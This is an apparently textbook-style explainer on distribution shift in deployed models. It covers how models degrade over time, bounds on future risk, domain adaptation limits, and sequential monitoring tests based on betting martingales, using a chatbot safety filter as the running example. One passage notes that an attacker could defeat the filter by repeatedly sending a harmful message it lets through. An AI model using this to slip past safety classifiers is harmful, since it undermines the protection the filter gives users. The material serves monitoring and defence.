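When changes recur, the running risk may never reach the limit. If the filter alternates between 800 steps at 5% risk and 200 steps at 25%, its running risk never rises above 9%, even though one message in five arrives while the risk is two and a half times the limit.

An average over the last 200 steps would react faster. Its expected value reaches 10% about 50 steps after the jump. In the climb, it reaches 10% after about 350 steps, only 100 steps after the current risk does. But an error rate based on 200 cases typically differs from the true risk by about two percentage points through chance alone. The best window length depends on the shape of the future change.

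### How models have aged in practice

Researchers find out which patterns of change occur in real streams by training models on data up to some date and testing them on later data. *Drift Happens*, a 2026 study of neural networks, arranges the results in a matrix with a row for each training period and a column for each test period. The matrix shows how performance changes as the gap between training and testing widens.

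*Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) is an early collection of such tests, with five datasets and six prediction tasks. The "in-time" scores below are for held-out cases from the training years, and the "out-of-time" scores are for later years. All scores are accuracies in percent except those for deaths in hospital, which are AUCs. The AUC is the probability, also in percent, that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing would give an AUC of 50.

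| What the model predicts | Years covered | In-time score | Out-of-time score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, from a US yearbook photo | 1930–2013 | 98.0 | 79.5 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 2002–2017 | 58.1 | 54.1 |
| Readmission to hospital within 15 days | 2008–2019 | 73.0 | 61.3 |
| Death in hospital | 2008–2019 | 90.9 | 72.9 |
| Topic of a news article, from its headline | 2012–2018 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
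| Field of a research paper, from its title | 2007–2022 | 53.8 | 45.9 |

Performance on the satellite and hospital tasks declined as the gap widened, but the hospital test data cover only two three-year blocks, which are too few to show the shape of the decline. The headline and research paper models did best on the earliest test years. The yearbook models, trained on photos taken before 1970, were more accurate on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on photos from 1981 to 1986, so extrapolating the losses up to 1986 would have been too pessimistic.

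Yao and colleagues chose datasets with a clear drop in performance and a gradual change, and excluded those with sudden shifts, so the table can't show how common gradual drift is. They also tried 13 training methods, including several designed for changing data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, fitted four standard kinds of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. In 20,000 simulated deployments, they trained a model on the year of data before a random date, tested it at a random later date, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training. Performance deteriorated in 91% of the 128 combinations of dataset and model.

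Models deteriorated in several ways. Some errors grew slowly, while others stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. One neural network worked well for a year before it began to fail, although a simple linear model remained accurate on the same dataset. In other cases, the typical error stayed low but the gap between good and bad deployments widened. Errors in predicting flight delays and hospital waits sometimes followed a yearly cycle that was not visible in the original data. A neural network trained on three months of weather data had a more pronounced error cycle, with higher peaks, than one trained on a full year.

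A fixed model always gives the same answer to the same input, so its risk can change only if the data distribution does. Vela and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that drift in the data cannot fully explain why models degrade over time. They reach this conclusion partly because they chose datasets in which the target variable never changed abruptly, but the relation between inputs and target may have changed even where the target alone looked stable. Their experiments do show that error can rise suddenly on a stream that appears stable, and that one model can degrade badly on a stream where another does not.

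In a more recent example from consumer credit, Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, studied 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018. They trained a model to predict defaults using loans issued before 2010, then tested it on each year from 2010 to 2018. Its average AUC was 0.608, where 0.5 is equivalent to random guessing, and its performance declined gradually after 2012. A model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans averaged 0.661. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training data's age from that of its amount, so some of the difference may not be due to drift.

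Retraining once in the nine years and adjusting the predicted probabilities twice gave an average of 0.641, which captured more than half of the gain from yearly retraining. A rule triggered these updates when the data had changed enough. But Rahman and Tabassum set the rule's thresholds using results from all nine years, so its success does not show that a lender could have chosen the right moment in advance. They also assumed that all the outcomes for a year were known by the next decision, whereas real defaults take longer to appear.

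Nine yearly values also give little information about whether change was sudden or gradual. A jump in July and a steady drift from January to December can produce the same annual average. *Tracking Adaptation Time* (2026) similarly criticizes most benchmarks for change over time because they measure performance at separate dates and don't show how it changed in between.

Models can lose accuracy much faster when people are trying to evade them. Some malware uses algorithms to generate large numbers of web domain names, and security teams train detectors to recognize them. *DRIFT* (2026) tests three such detectors on data up to 2025. Detectors trained on 2017 data missed a substantial share of the names from algorithms introduced in later years. Those trained on 2023 data made few errors at first but deteriorated rapidly within one or two years. Malware authors can introduce a new algorithm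 at any time, so a detector's past rate of decline is a weak guide to when it will next fail.

### Language models and later text

Language models learn from text written over many years and then must handle text written later. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, studied three large collections of web text, the longest of which runs from 2013 to 2025. They measured properties such as the mix of topics and the frequency of different parts of speech, and found that the distance from the 2013 text grew almost every year. This is close to incremental drift, but there was also a sharp change in 2017. That year Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, began to cover more websites, and the number of distinct sites doubled in one collection and tripled in the other two. A jump in a stream can therefore come from a change in how people collect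 the data, even if the world has hardly changed.

Thomas and colleagues then trained a separate small language model on each year of text and tested it on every other year. They compared its loss on each test year with the loss of the model trained on that year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the number of years between training and testing. It was also larger when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Deployed models mostly face newer text. Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, compared a model trained on news from January 2012 with one updated every month. On later news, the old model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 30% higher.

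Scores on practical tasks don't always fall on newer cases. Thomas and colleagues tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated questions. With newer cases, both versions got worse at predicting which papers a scientific text cites but better at answering questions about news articles.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the reported decline is real. In *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024), language models predicted events in the daily news, and their accuracy fell over time even when they could consult recent articles. By contrast, *Test of Time* (2025) reports that, over 26 months, eight leading models showed no decline after the end of their training data. A language model wrote the questions for that study from research papers. When the researchers had a language model reword questions from two other kinds of test without changing the answers, the decline on those tests disappeared.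 This may be because models remember the original wording of older questions, an advantage that rewording removes. If so, some reported declines reflect inflated scores on old questions more than any difficulty with new ones.

### How far ahead the pattern was visible

Of the types of drift that Webb and colleagues define, only cyclical drift with some fixed element, such as a constant period, is inherently predictable. Some other changes can be anticipated, such as a new company policy announced in advance, but others, such as a stock market crash, are hard to foresee.

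Smooth drift allows useful short-term forecasts. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 openly available language models on 12 datasets with dated cases, including medical, legal and patent texts. They predicted each model's score in the next period from its earlier scores. Using only the most recent score reduced the average error by about a third for yearly forecasts and a fifth for monthly ones, compared with averaging all past scores. For monthly forecasts, methods that model the trend did better still. Older scores were less useful, and relying on them increased the largest errors most. On a benchmark of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score more than doubled when the latest available score was 12 months old rather than one month old.

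These are average errors on streams that mostly changed slowly, and they don't limit how large the next error can be. Two of the same collections of web text extend far enough to show a change that extrapolating from earlier data would have missed. In both, a detector's estimate of the probability that a text was written by AI was flat until the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then rose sharply.

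Forecasting a whole model is harder than forecasting its score. Madaan and colleagues took models trained on successive periods and tried to build one for the future, either by averaging the past parameters or by extending their trend. They tested several methods on news, research papers, satellite images and yearbook photos. None consistently beat the latest model, and extending the trend did worse than keeping that model. In one experiment, they used future data to find how far they should have extended the trend. The best distance was sometimes negative, meaning that the parameters should have moved backwards. The difficulty, they argue, is that without strong assumptions about how the data change, the future can be arbitrarily different from the past.

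Predicting how a stream will change requires assumptions because there are so many possible paths. Žliobaitė points out that even if each case comes from one of only two distributions, a stream of t steps can follow 2^t patterns, which is more than a million for 20 steps. Designers of adaptive systems usually assume that the next case will come from the same distribution as the last one, although Žliobaitė observes that they rarely say so. The forecast that next year's score will equal this year's relies on much the same assumption. For the mix of topics in web text, that forecast would have been least accurate in 2017, when the archive changed its coverage.

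## Why past performance does not bound future risk under an unconstrained shift

A bound on future risk is a number that the risk at the next step will rarely exceed. The 8.9% from the 1,000 calibration cases was a valid bound as long as the distribution stayed fixed. If nothing limits how the distribution can change, the only valid bound is 100%, however long and good the model's record is.

### Two streams with the same past

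Suppose the chatbot filter has run for t steps at a risk of 5% on each of two streams, which have the same distributions up to step t. In the first, the distribution never changes, so the risk at step t + 1 is still 5%. In the second, every message from step t + 1 onwards is one that the filter gets wrong, so the risk is 100%. The developers found 50 such messages among the calibration cases. An attacker who discovers one harmful message that the filter allows can produce the second stream by sending it repeatedly.

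Let U be an upper bound on the risk at step t + 1, computed in any way from the calibration data and the log. The operator wants U to hold with probability at least 95%, whichever of the two streams the filter is in.

1. In the second stream, the risk at step t + 1 is 1, so U can hold there with probability at least 95% only if U equals 1 with at least that probability.
2. U depends only on data from before step t + 1, and those data have the same distribution in both streams.
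3. U therefore also equals 1 with probability at least 95% in the first stream, where the true risk is 5%.

An upper bound of 1 is uninformative, because risk can never exceed 1. The argument doesn't depend on how U is computed or on the number of steps, so a million good steps don't justify a tighter upper bound than ten do. By the same reasoning, the only valid lower bound is 0, because the stream could from now on contain only cases the filter gets right.

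If the operator can rule out the second stream, but not one in which 30% of the next messages are errors, the bound must still be at least 30%. In general, a valid bound can't be lower than the highest next-step risk among the streams that share the same past and that the operator hasn't ruled out. Past data can't distinguish between these streams, so the operator can rule one out only by making an assumption.

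Timans and colleagues place no conditions on the shift, so they don't try to bound future risk. They test whether the risk has already exceeded its limit, and the next section describes such tests. If a test finds no violation, that result covers only the steps already logged.

### Learning from mistakes

A filter that learned from each new label would soon recover from the attacker's repeated message. It would not recover from every stream, however. For any deterministic predictor, including one that retrains itself at every step, some sequence of labels contradicts every prediction. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, constructs it for labels that are 0 or 1. Run the predictor before it has any labels and make the first label the opposite of its prediction. Then give the predictor that label, make the second label the opposite of the next prediction, and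 so on:

y_(t+1) = 1 − p(y_1, …, y_t),

where p(y_1, …, y_t) is the prediction based on the labels so far. This is a diagonal argument, a kind of proof that defeats every candidate by building an object that differs from it somewhere. If the predictor also uses inputs, one can fix the inputs in advance and choose the labels by the same rule.

For example, suppose each label is the opposite of what the predictor predicts, and the predictor always predicts the more common label so far, or 0 if there is a tie. It first predicts 0, so the first label is 1. It then predicts 1, so the second label is 0, which restores the tie. The labels keep alternating between 1 and 0, and the predictor is wrong every time. A better predictor would get these alternating labels right, but the same rule would then produce a different sequence, on which the better predictor is also wrong every time.

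These sequences need only be slightly more complex than the predictor they defeat. Legg measures a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and a program for a defeating sequence needs only the predictor's own code plus a short instruction to reverse its output. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be roughly that complex itself. A more powerful predictor can handle more streams, but some will always defeat it.

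Random guessing helps somewhat, since a predictor that tosses a fair coin is right half the time on average if the labels don't depend on the toss. But Legg, crediting the statistician Philip Dawid with an earlier version of the point, notes that a sequence can always take the label the predictor is less likely to choose. The predictor then does no better than the coin. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) applies the idea to forecasters that give probabilities. A program computes the forecaster's probability of a 1 to within 1/8, then makes the next label 1 if the estimate is at most 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The forecaster never gives the actual label a probability above 5/8, even though the labels follow a fixed rule. This result does not rule out guarantees for a limited number of steps or a restricted class of streams.

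Each of these sequences is easy for some other predictor, since the program that generates a sequence can also predict it perfectly. But the developer must choose a predictor before knowing the sequence. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who used it in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for inductive reasoning. Putnam showed that no program can eventually detect every pattern that a program can generate. A weighted mixture of all computable distributions would detect every such pattern, but no program can compute that mixture. It would also be right only eventually, which does not bound the risk at any particular step.

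The diagonal argument assumes that the predictor must output a single label. Methods that can output a set of labels can still control their average error over a long run, as a later section explains.

### How far the risk can move

The second stream is possible only if the distribution can change a great deal in one step. The total variation distance, written TV, makes this precise. Let P and Q be two distributions of cases, and let ℓ(z) be the model's loss on case z, between 0 and 1. The difference between the two risks is

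R_Q − R_P = sum over all cases z of (Q(z) − P(z)) × ℓ(z).

Let A be the set of cases that are more probable under Q than under P. Every term outside A is zero or negative, so leaving those terms out can't make the sum smaller. Inside A, the loss is at most 1. The difference is therefore at most Q(A) − P(A), which is the total variation distance. Exchanging P and Q gives the same limit on how far the risk can fall, so

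|R_Q − R_P| ≤ TV(P, Q).

No smaller limit holds in general, because the two sides are equal when the loss is 1 on every case in A and 0 on all others. *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides by Mohri, gives an example in which the change in risk equals the change in the probability that the model's answer is wrong. The second stream is another example if it contains the filter's errors in their old proportions, because the total variation distance is then 0.95 and the risk rises by 95 points.

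The ban on questions about picking locks raised the risk by close to the limit. It changed the correct answer for 10% of messages, a distance of 0.1, and the risk rose by 9.6 points. When the share of hard messages grew from 10% to 50%, the distance was 0.4, but the risk rose by only 7.2 points because the filter still handled most hard messages correctly.

Over several steps, the distance between the first and last distributions can't exceed the sum of the distances between neighboring ones. If the distribution moves by at most ε at each step, then after k steps

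R_(t+k) ≤ R_t + kε.

With a risk of 5% now and a change of at most 0.001 per step, the risk after 100 steps is at most 5% + 100 × 0.1%, or 15%. It reaches 15% if, at each step, 0.1% of the probability moves from cases the filter gets right to cases it gets wrong. After 950 steps, the bound is 100%, so it no longer rules out any level of risk. The operator doesn't know the current risk exactly, and starting from the calibration bound of 8.9% instead of 5% gives a bound of 18.9% after 100 steps.

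Without a limit on the distance, a single step can have a distance of 1, and the inequality allows any risk. We can't infer this limit from the log because, by the same two-stream argument, a stream that has never moved by more than 0.001 per step may still move by 1 tomorrow. Even past distances are hard to measure. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that, for arbitrary distributions, this distance cannot be accurately estimated from finite samples. For instance, two samples of 1,000 long messages will probably have no message in common, whether or not they come from the same distribution.

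### What new inputs without labels can add

At time t, the operator has no cases from step t + 1. Domain adaptation is an easier problem, in which developers have labelled cases from a source distribution and unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, called the target. Even then, the error on the target depends on something that is not in the data.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues consider a class of classifiers with two possible answers, such as all the filters that a developer could obtain by changing a model's parameters. Apart from sampling error, they prove that every classifier h in the class satisfies

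target error of h ≤ source error of h + d/2 + λ.

The divergence, d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ, based on disagreements between classifiers in this class. Two classifiers may disagree more often on source inputs than on target inputs, or the reverse, and d/2 is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs in the class. The value of d/2 never exceeds the total variation distance between the two input distributions, and developers can estimate it from unlabelled samples if the class is not too flexible.

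The last term, λ, concerns the best shared classifier, h*, which is the member of the class with the lowest sum of source error and target error. That sum is λ. The proof has three steps:

1. On target cases, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree.
2. The rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs is at most d/2 higher than the rate on source inputs.
3. On source cases, h and h* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their source errors.

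Adding these together gives the source error of h, d/2 and the two errors of h*, which make up λ.

The lock-picking ban shows why λ matters. Users sent the same messages as before, so d is zero. But any classifier that gets a lock-picking question right under the old policy gets it wrong under the new one, and vice versa. Since these questions make up 10% of messages, λ is at least 10%. If the class contains a classifier that makes no other mistakes, λ is exactly 10%. Adding the filter's source error of 3.8% gives a bound of 13.8%, just above the actual risk of 13.4%.

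The company can calculate this because it wrote the new policy. Someone with only the old labels and the new messages could not, because the messages would be the same whether no answers changed, making λ zero, or all of them did, making it 100%. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) finds a term of this kind in most of the bounds it reviews and notes that measuring it usually requires at least some target labels. One can assume that λ is small because a good shared classifier ought to exist. That may be reasonable for two users who largely agree on what counts as spam, but it is an assumption about the new labels.

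More recent bounds replace λ with a direct measure of concept shift. Chen and Xia derive one such bound from their matching of old and new inputs. It still requires labels from the new distribution, and it assumes that small changes in an input cause only limited changes in the model's output and loss.

### Covariate shift and similar inputs are not enough

Assuming covariate shift, where the correct answer for each input stays the same, does not remove the need for λ. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even if the new inputs also resemble the old ones, the old labels are not enough, whatever algorithm the developers use and however much data they have.

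The construction places points at equal intervals along a line. Suppose there are 2,000 points, numbered 1 to 2,000. The source distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, which all have label 0. The target distribution is uniform over the even-numbered points. Each classifier in the class is a threshold that gives label 1 to everything to the left of some position and 0 to everything else.

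Two thresholds disagree only on the points between them. Because odd and even points alternate, the share of all odd points that fall in any stretch of the line differs from the share of all even points that do by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the divergence is tiny. Covariate shift also holds, because no point occurs in both distributions and so no point can have a different label in each.

But the even points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. Covariate shift holds in both cases, and in both the developers see only odd points with label 0 and even points without labels. Any classifier they choose gets each even point wrong under one labeling and right under the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more. From this, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues conclude that for every algorithm there is a labeling under which its error is at least 50%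 with probability at least 50%. The value of λ is zero if the even points have label 0 and close to 100% if they have label 1, but the developers can't tell which without target labels.

The example would change little if each missing point had a very small probability under the source distribution. This would restore the overlap, but a sample of realistic size would still contain hardly any of those points.

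A second theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are also not enough if the divergence is large. Ben-David, Blitzer and two co-authors had already proved in 2006 that a small divergence and a small λ are together sufficient. Covariate shift therefore can't replace either condition, and it isn't needed when both hold.

Reweighting old cases to match the new inputs can do harm. Suppose source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 0 between 0.7 and 0.9 and label 1 everywhere else. The best threshold rule for these data predicts 1 below 0.7 and 0 above it, with an error of 10%. All target inputs lie between 0.9 and 1. If their label is still 1, the old rule gets them all wrong, while a rule fitted to reweighted data gets them all right. If a concept shift has changed their label to 0, the old rule is always right and the reweighted one is always wrong. Without target labels,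 the developers have the same data in both cases, so they can't tell whether to reweight.

Even when the assumptions are strong enough to make success possible, the amount of data required can be absurd. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (2012), study a very favorable case, which Redko and colleagues summarize. Covariate shift holds, every target input is at least half as probable under the source distribution as under the target, and all target cases have the same label. A single target label would settle which one it is. Without it, no algorithm can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the two samples together contain at least

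√( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × number of possible inputs )

cases. If an input consists of just 100 yes-or-no answers and both ε and δ are 5%, that is about 10^15 cases. Roughly speaking, the old labels become useful only once the same input has turned up in both samples.

### What each unknown takes away

An unconstrained shift has an unknown source, size, speed and timing. Knowing something about any one of these could rule out the second stream.

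The first company's filter errs on 2% of easy messages and 20% of hard ones. If the operator knows that only the mix of easy and hard messages can change, the risk can never exceed 20%, however suddenly the mix changes. If the operator knows only that the shift is a covariate shift, there is no such ceiling, because the new inputs could consist entirely of messages that the filter gets wrong. If the labels can change as well, the filter may start to misclassify even messages that it has always handled correctly.

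A limit on the size of the shift bounds future risk without any knowledge of the source. If the distribution always stays within a total variation distance of 0.1 from P_0, this filter's risk never exceeds 3.8% + 10%, or 13.8%. Without such a limit, small changes can add up until the distribution no longer overlaps with P_0 at all.

A limit on the speed of the shift is useful only for the near future, because the bound rises with every step, but it gives the operator time to collect new labels. If only the total size of the shift is limited, the whole change may happen at the next step, so the operator must plan for 13.8% immediately.

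Knowing when a change can happen is useful even if the change could be complete. If the company revises its policy only on the first day of each month and nothing else changes, the old bound holds until the end of the month, and the staff know when to label a new sample. If they don't know when the policy will change, a sample labelled yesterday may already be out of date.

Such a limit is useful only if the stream stays within it, and a limit set too high may give a bound that is valid but too loose to help. A later section explains how to choose and defend these limits.

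### Does the argument need an adversary?

One could object that the two-stream argument is irrelevant to most natural change, because a stream made up entirely of a filter's mistakes looks like the work of an adversary. Some filters have adversaries, as do the malware detectors in the previous section. But a hospital's new scanner does not produce images chosen to fool a diagnostic model, and an epidemic does not depend on which X-rays the model misreads.

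The argument requires only that the operator has not ruled out the second stream and wants a bound that holds in every remaining stream. The second stream need not be likely, and nobody has to choose it. Timans and colleagues describe monitoring as a game between a forecaster and nature, but remark that nature has no obvious incentive to match the forecasts. A shift can raise the risk without anyone intending it to. The company that banned questions about picking locks was not trying to defeat its own filter, but the ban more than tripled the risk.

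Assuming that nature is simple does not rule out bad streams either. The majority predictor failed on labels that merely alternated, as they might in a process that switches between two states. Sterkenburg also quotes the statistician Mark Schervish as saying that, as far as he knows, nature is not subject to the computability restrictions that bind statisticians.

Judging the second stream too improbable to matter requires a probability distribution over streams, which is an assumption about how they change. The judgment may well be right, and engineers routinely accept small probabilities of disaster. Sterkenburg describes a widely held view among Bayesians, who represent beliefs as probabilities and update them on evidence, that the starting probabilities express assumptions that suit some circumstances but not others and that nobody can justify absolutely. A similar principle in machine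 learning, often summarized as "no free lunch", is that every learning algorithm relies on assumptions that make it succeed in some situations and fail in others.

The log is weak evidence that jumps are rare. Suppose, generously, that jumps occur independently with the same unknown probability at every step, and that the operator would have noticed any jump. After 1,000 steps without one, the 95% upper confidence limit on that probability is about 0.3% per step. At that rate, the probability of at least one jump in the next 1,000 steps is 95%. An operator who believes that jumps are much rarer needs a reason from outside the log, such as knowing when the hospital plans to replace its scanners.

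## Detecting a risk violation when labels arrive

An operator who cannot bound future risk can still detect that the risk has already risen if someone labels the cases. Each label adds a loss to the filter's log, and the operator has to decide when the losses are too high to be explained by chance. False alarms can be expensive, and Timans and colleagues give the example of one that stops a factory's production line. But waiting for overwhelming evidence exposes users to a bad model for longer.

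### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose the operator labels a new sample of messages every month and runs a standard statistical test on it. If the risk is within its limit, the test has a 10% probability of a false alarm. Over a year, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^12, or about 72%.

Testing the whole log again after each new case has the same problem, although the tests then overlap and often err together. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this with random sequences of zeros and ones, in which a one had a probability of 60%. They used the textbook normal approximation to compute a lower confidence bound on this probability, with an error allowance of 10%. When they computed the bound once per sequence, it was too high in about 10% of cases, as intended. When they recomputed it as each sequence grew to 1,000 draws, the share of sequences in which it had been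 too high at any point soon passed 10%. This share would approach 100% if the sequences never ended, because the average of every sequence eventually rises far enough above 60% to make the bound too high.

The Bonferroni correction can deal with this by splitting the 10% allowance among all future tests. The first test might get 5%, the second 2.5%, and so on. The tenth test gets only about 0.01%, so it requires very strong evidence. In the simulation, bounds corrected this way did not get closer to the true value as data accumulated. Allowances that shrink more slowly, in proportion to 1/i² for the i-th test, gave better bounds, but they were still looser than necessary. The correction adds up the error probabilities as if no two tests ever erred together, but consecutive tests share nearly all their data, so they tend to err together.

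### Comparing the running risk with the source risk

Podkopaev and Ramdas instead use a lower bound that is valid at all times, which means that the probability of its ever being too high, at any step, is at most a chosen amount. Their monitor works as follows, for a false alarm rate of δ:

1. Before deployment, use labelled source cases to compute an upper bound U on the source risk R_0. The probability that U is too low is at most δ/2.
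2. After each new label, compute a lower bound L_t on the running risk. The probability that L_t is ever too high is at most δ/2.
3. Raise an alarm if L_t exceeds U plus a tolerance.

If the running risk never exceeds R_0 plus the tolerance, L_t can exceed U plus the tolerance only if one of the two bounds is wrong. The probability of this is at most δ/2 + δ/2 = δ, however long the monitor runs. The operator can also replace U plus the tolerance with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%.

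For the filter with 50 errors in 1,000 calibration cases, U is 8.9% if δ/2 is 5%. A tolerance of five percentage points puts the alarm level at 13.9%. If the filter runs at a risk of 5% for 1,000 steps and the risk then jumps to 25%, the running risk passes 13.9% about 800 steps after the jump, and the lower bound passes it later. Bounds that adjust to the variance of the losses shorten the delay. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas used such a bound to reduce the margin for U to about 2.5 points with 1,000 source cases.

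The lower bound must also allow for drift. Some of the tightest bounds assume that every loss has the same expected value, so Podkopaev and Ramdas use a slightly looser bound that lets the expected value change at each step, as long as the cases are independent. They tested the monitor on a stream in which the share of class 1 rose from 25% to 85%, in steps of ten points every 200 cases. It consistently detected the harmful rise in risk. But with a tolerance of five points, the current risk crossed the limit after 400 cases, while the running risk crossed it only after about 950.

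The experiments with distorted images described earlier used the same monitor. The digit classifier received images in batches of 50. Podkopaev and Ramdas repeated the test with five separately trained networks, and moving the digit within the image was still consistently harmful. For photographs, they calibrated a model's sets of answers to miss the true label at most 10% of the time and tolerated an increase of five percentage points. Lowering the 10% limit to 5% made the sets larger and reduced the damage from fog, but the densest fog still set off the alarm. In all these runs the distortion was present from the first monitored image, so no earlier period of good performance held the average down.

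One could also raise an alarm at any sign that the cases are no longer independent draws from one distribution. Conformal test martingales do this by ranking each new case against all earlier ones. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a version that ranked cases by how badly the model did on them. It failed to detect a harmful shift present from the start, because the later cases looked like the earlier ones. When 100 source cases came first, it detected a shift that lowered accuracy by more than ten points, but only in a small fraction of runs. It also behaved much the same under slow drift whether the drift was harmful or harmless.

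*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends the comparison of running risk with source risk to models that keep changing after deployment.

### Betting that the risk is above its limit

Because the running risk can stay low while the current risk is high, Timans and colleagues test the current risk directly. For a limit ε, their hypotheses are:

- H_0: at every step, the expected loss given everything that happened before is at most ε.
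- H_1: at some step, it is above ε.

The words "given everything that happened before" allow cases to depend on earlier ones. If the running risk exceeds ε, H_0 must be false, because an average can't be above ε unless at least one of its terms is. But H_0 can also be false while the running risk is below ε.

To test H_0, imagine a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at each step that the loss will be above ε. The gambler chooses the size of the bet, λ_t, using only the losses from earlier steps. Then the label arrives, and the loss z_t changes the gambler's wealth to

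M_t = M_(t−1) × (1 + λ_t (z_t − ε)), with M_0 = 1.

After t steps, the wealth is the product of t such factors. The bet must be at least 0 and below 1/ε so that the wealth never becomes negative. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/δ.

Suppose ε and δ are both 0.1 and the gambler always bets 2. An error multiplies the wealth by 1 + 2 × 0.9, or 2.8, and a correct answer multiplies it by 1 − 2 × 0.1, or 0.8. The alarm level is 10, so three errors in a row at the start would raise the alarm, since 2.8³ is about 22.

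If the risk is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. At a lower risk, it is below 1. Under H_0, then, no betting strategy makes the expected wealth grow. Mathematicians call a wealth process with this property a supermartingale.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, states that a supermartingale that starts at 1 and is never negative has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ. If many gamblers each started with 1 and stopped on reaching 10, and more than 10% of them got there, their average wealth would be above 1 even if all the others lost everything. But no stopping rule can make an unfavorable game favorable, so at most 10% can get there. A test that raises an alarm at 10 therefore has a false alarm rate of at most 10% over any number of steps.

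### Quiet periods and delay

How fast the alarm comes depends on the logarithm of the wealth, because logarithms turn the product into a sum. At a risk of 30%, the logarithm rises on average by

0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 ≈ 0.153

per step. It has to reach ln 10, about 2.30, which takes about 15 steps. Reducing the false alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the alarm level to 100 and only doubles the delay, to about 30 steps.

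A quiet period before the violation matters much more. At a risk of 5%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.161 per step. After 100 steps the wealth is typically about one ten-millionth, and the gambler has to win back the loss after the risk jumps to 30%. The alarm then takes (2.30 + 16.05) / 0.153, or about 120 steps. After 1,000 quiet steps, it would take nearly 1,070.

A fixed bet can also be too large. At a risk of 15%, the logarithm of the wealth falls by about 0.035 per step with a bet of 2, even though the risk is over the limit. The wealth tends to grow only if the risk is above about 17.8%. For losses of 0 or 1 and a constant risk p above ε, the bet that makes wealth grow fastest is

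λ = (p − ε) / (ε(1 − ε)).

This is about 2.2 for a risk of 30% and 0.56 for a risk of 15%. With the smaller bet, the monitor would detect a risk of 15% in about 190 steps. But the operator doesn't know p in advance.

### Adaptive bets, windows and restarts

Timans and colleagues therefore let the bet depend on the log. If m is the average of the earlier losses and v is their variance, the bet is

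λ_t = (m − ε) / (v + (m − ε)²),

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1/(2ε), which is 5 in the example. This approximates the bet that makes the wealth grow fastest. While the average loss is below ε, the gambler bets nothing and keeps the money. After 100 steps at 5%, the wealth is then probably still close to one unit, apart from the results of a few early bets.

However, the gambler doesn't start betting again immediately after the jump, because the average loss still includes the quiet period. If the risk jumps from 5% to 30% after 100 quiet steps, the average loss takes about 25 more steps to pass 10%. After 1,000 quiet steps, it takes about 250. The gambler's first bets are also small when betting resumes.

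A sliding window, which uses only the most recent losses, makes the monitor react faster. With a window of 50 steps, the average passes 10% about ten steps after the jump, however long the quiet period lasted. But when the risk is 5%, the average of 50 losses is above 10% about 4% of the time by chance, which leads to bets that tend to lose money.

Timans and colleagues warn that windows can also make false alarms more likely. Ville's inequality still applies if the window only affects the size of the bet, because the bet still depends only on earlier losses. But if the monitor also drops old factors from the product, the gambler in effect keeps starting over, and the inequality limits the probability of a false alarm for each start but not for all of them together.

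Other methods restart deliberately. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) builds on detectors in which a new gambler starts at every step with one unit of money. One version raises an alarm when the gamblers' total wealth reaches a chosen level. If nothing changes, the average number of steps to a false alarm is at least that level, for example at least 10,000 steps for a level of 10,000. At a risk of 30%, a gambler who starts at the jump and always bets 2 reaches 10,000 in about 60 steps, however long the quiet period lasted. However, the guarantee covers only the average time, and a false alarm may be certain to occur eventually.

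In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the lifetime limit on false alarms by dividing one unit of money among all the gamblers in advance. The shares shrink slowly from earlier gamblers to later ones. With these shares and a fixed bet of 2, the alarm in the example would come within about 68 steps instead of 120 after 100 quiet steps, and within about 88 steps instead of nearly 1,070 after 1,000 quiet steps.

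They also prove that for any monitor with a lifetime limit on false alarms, the delay must grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of the quiet period's length. Their own monitor uses the same kind of betting, but instead of losses it tracks scores computed from inputs. In a test where heavily corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, its median delay was 51 steps, compared with 245 for an earlier betting method without restarts.

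### Which thresholds are still standing

A filter's risk depends on the score at which it blocks a message, so Timans and colleagues run a separate wealth process for each candidate threshold. At every step, the thresholds whose wealth is below 1/δ remain candidates. If this set stays the same size, the operator probably has stable thresholds to choose from. If it becomes empty, no threshold has kept the risk within its limit, and the model needs an update.

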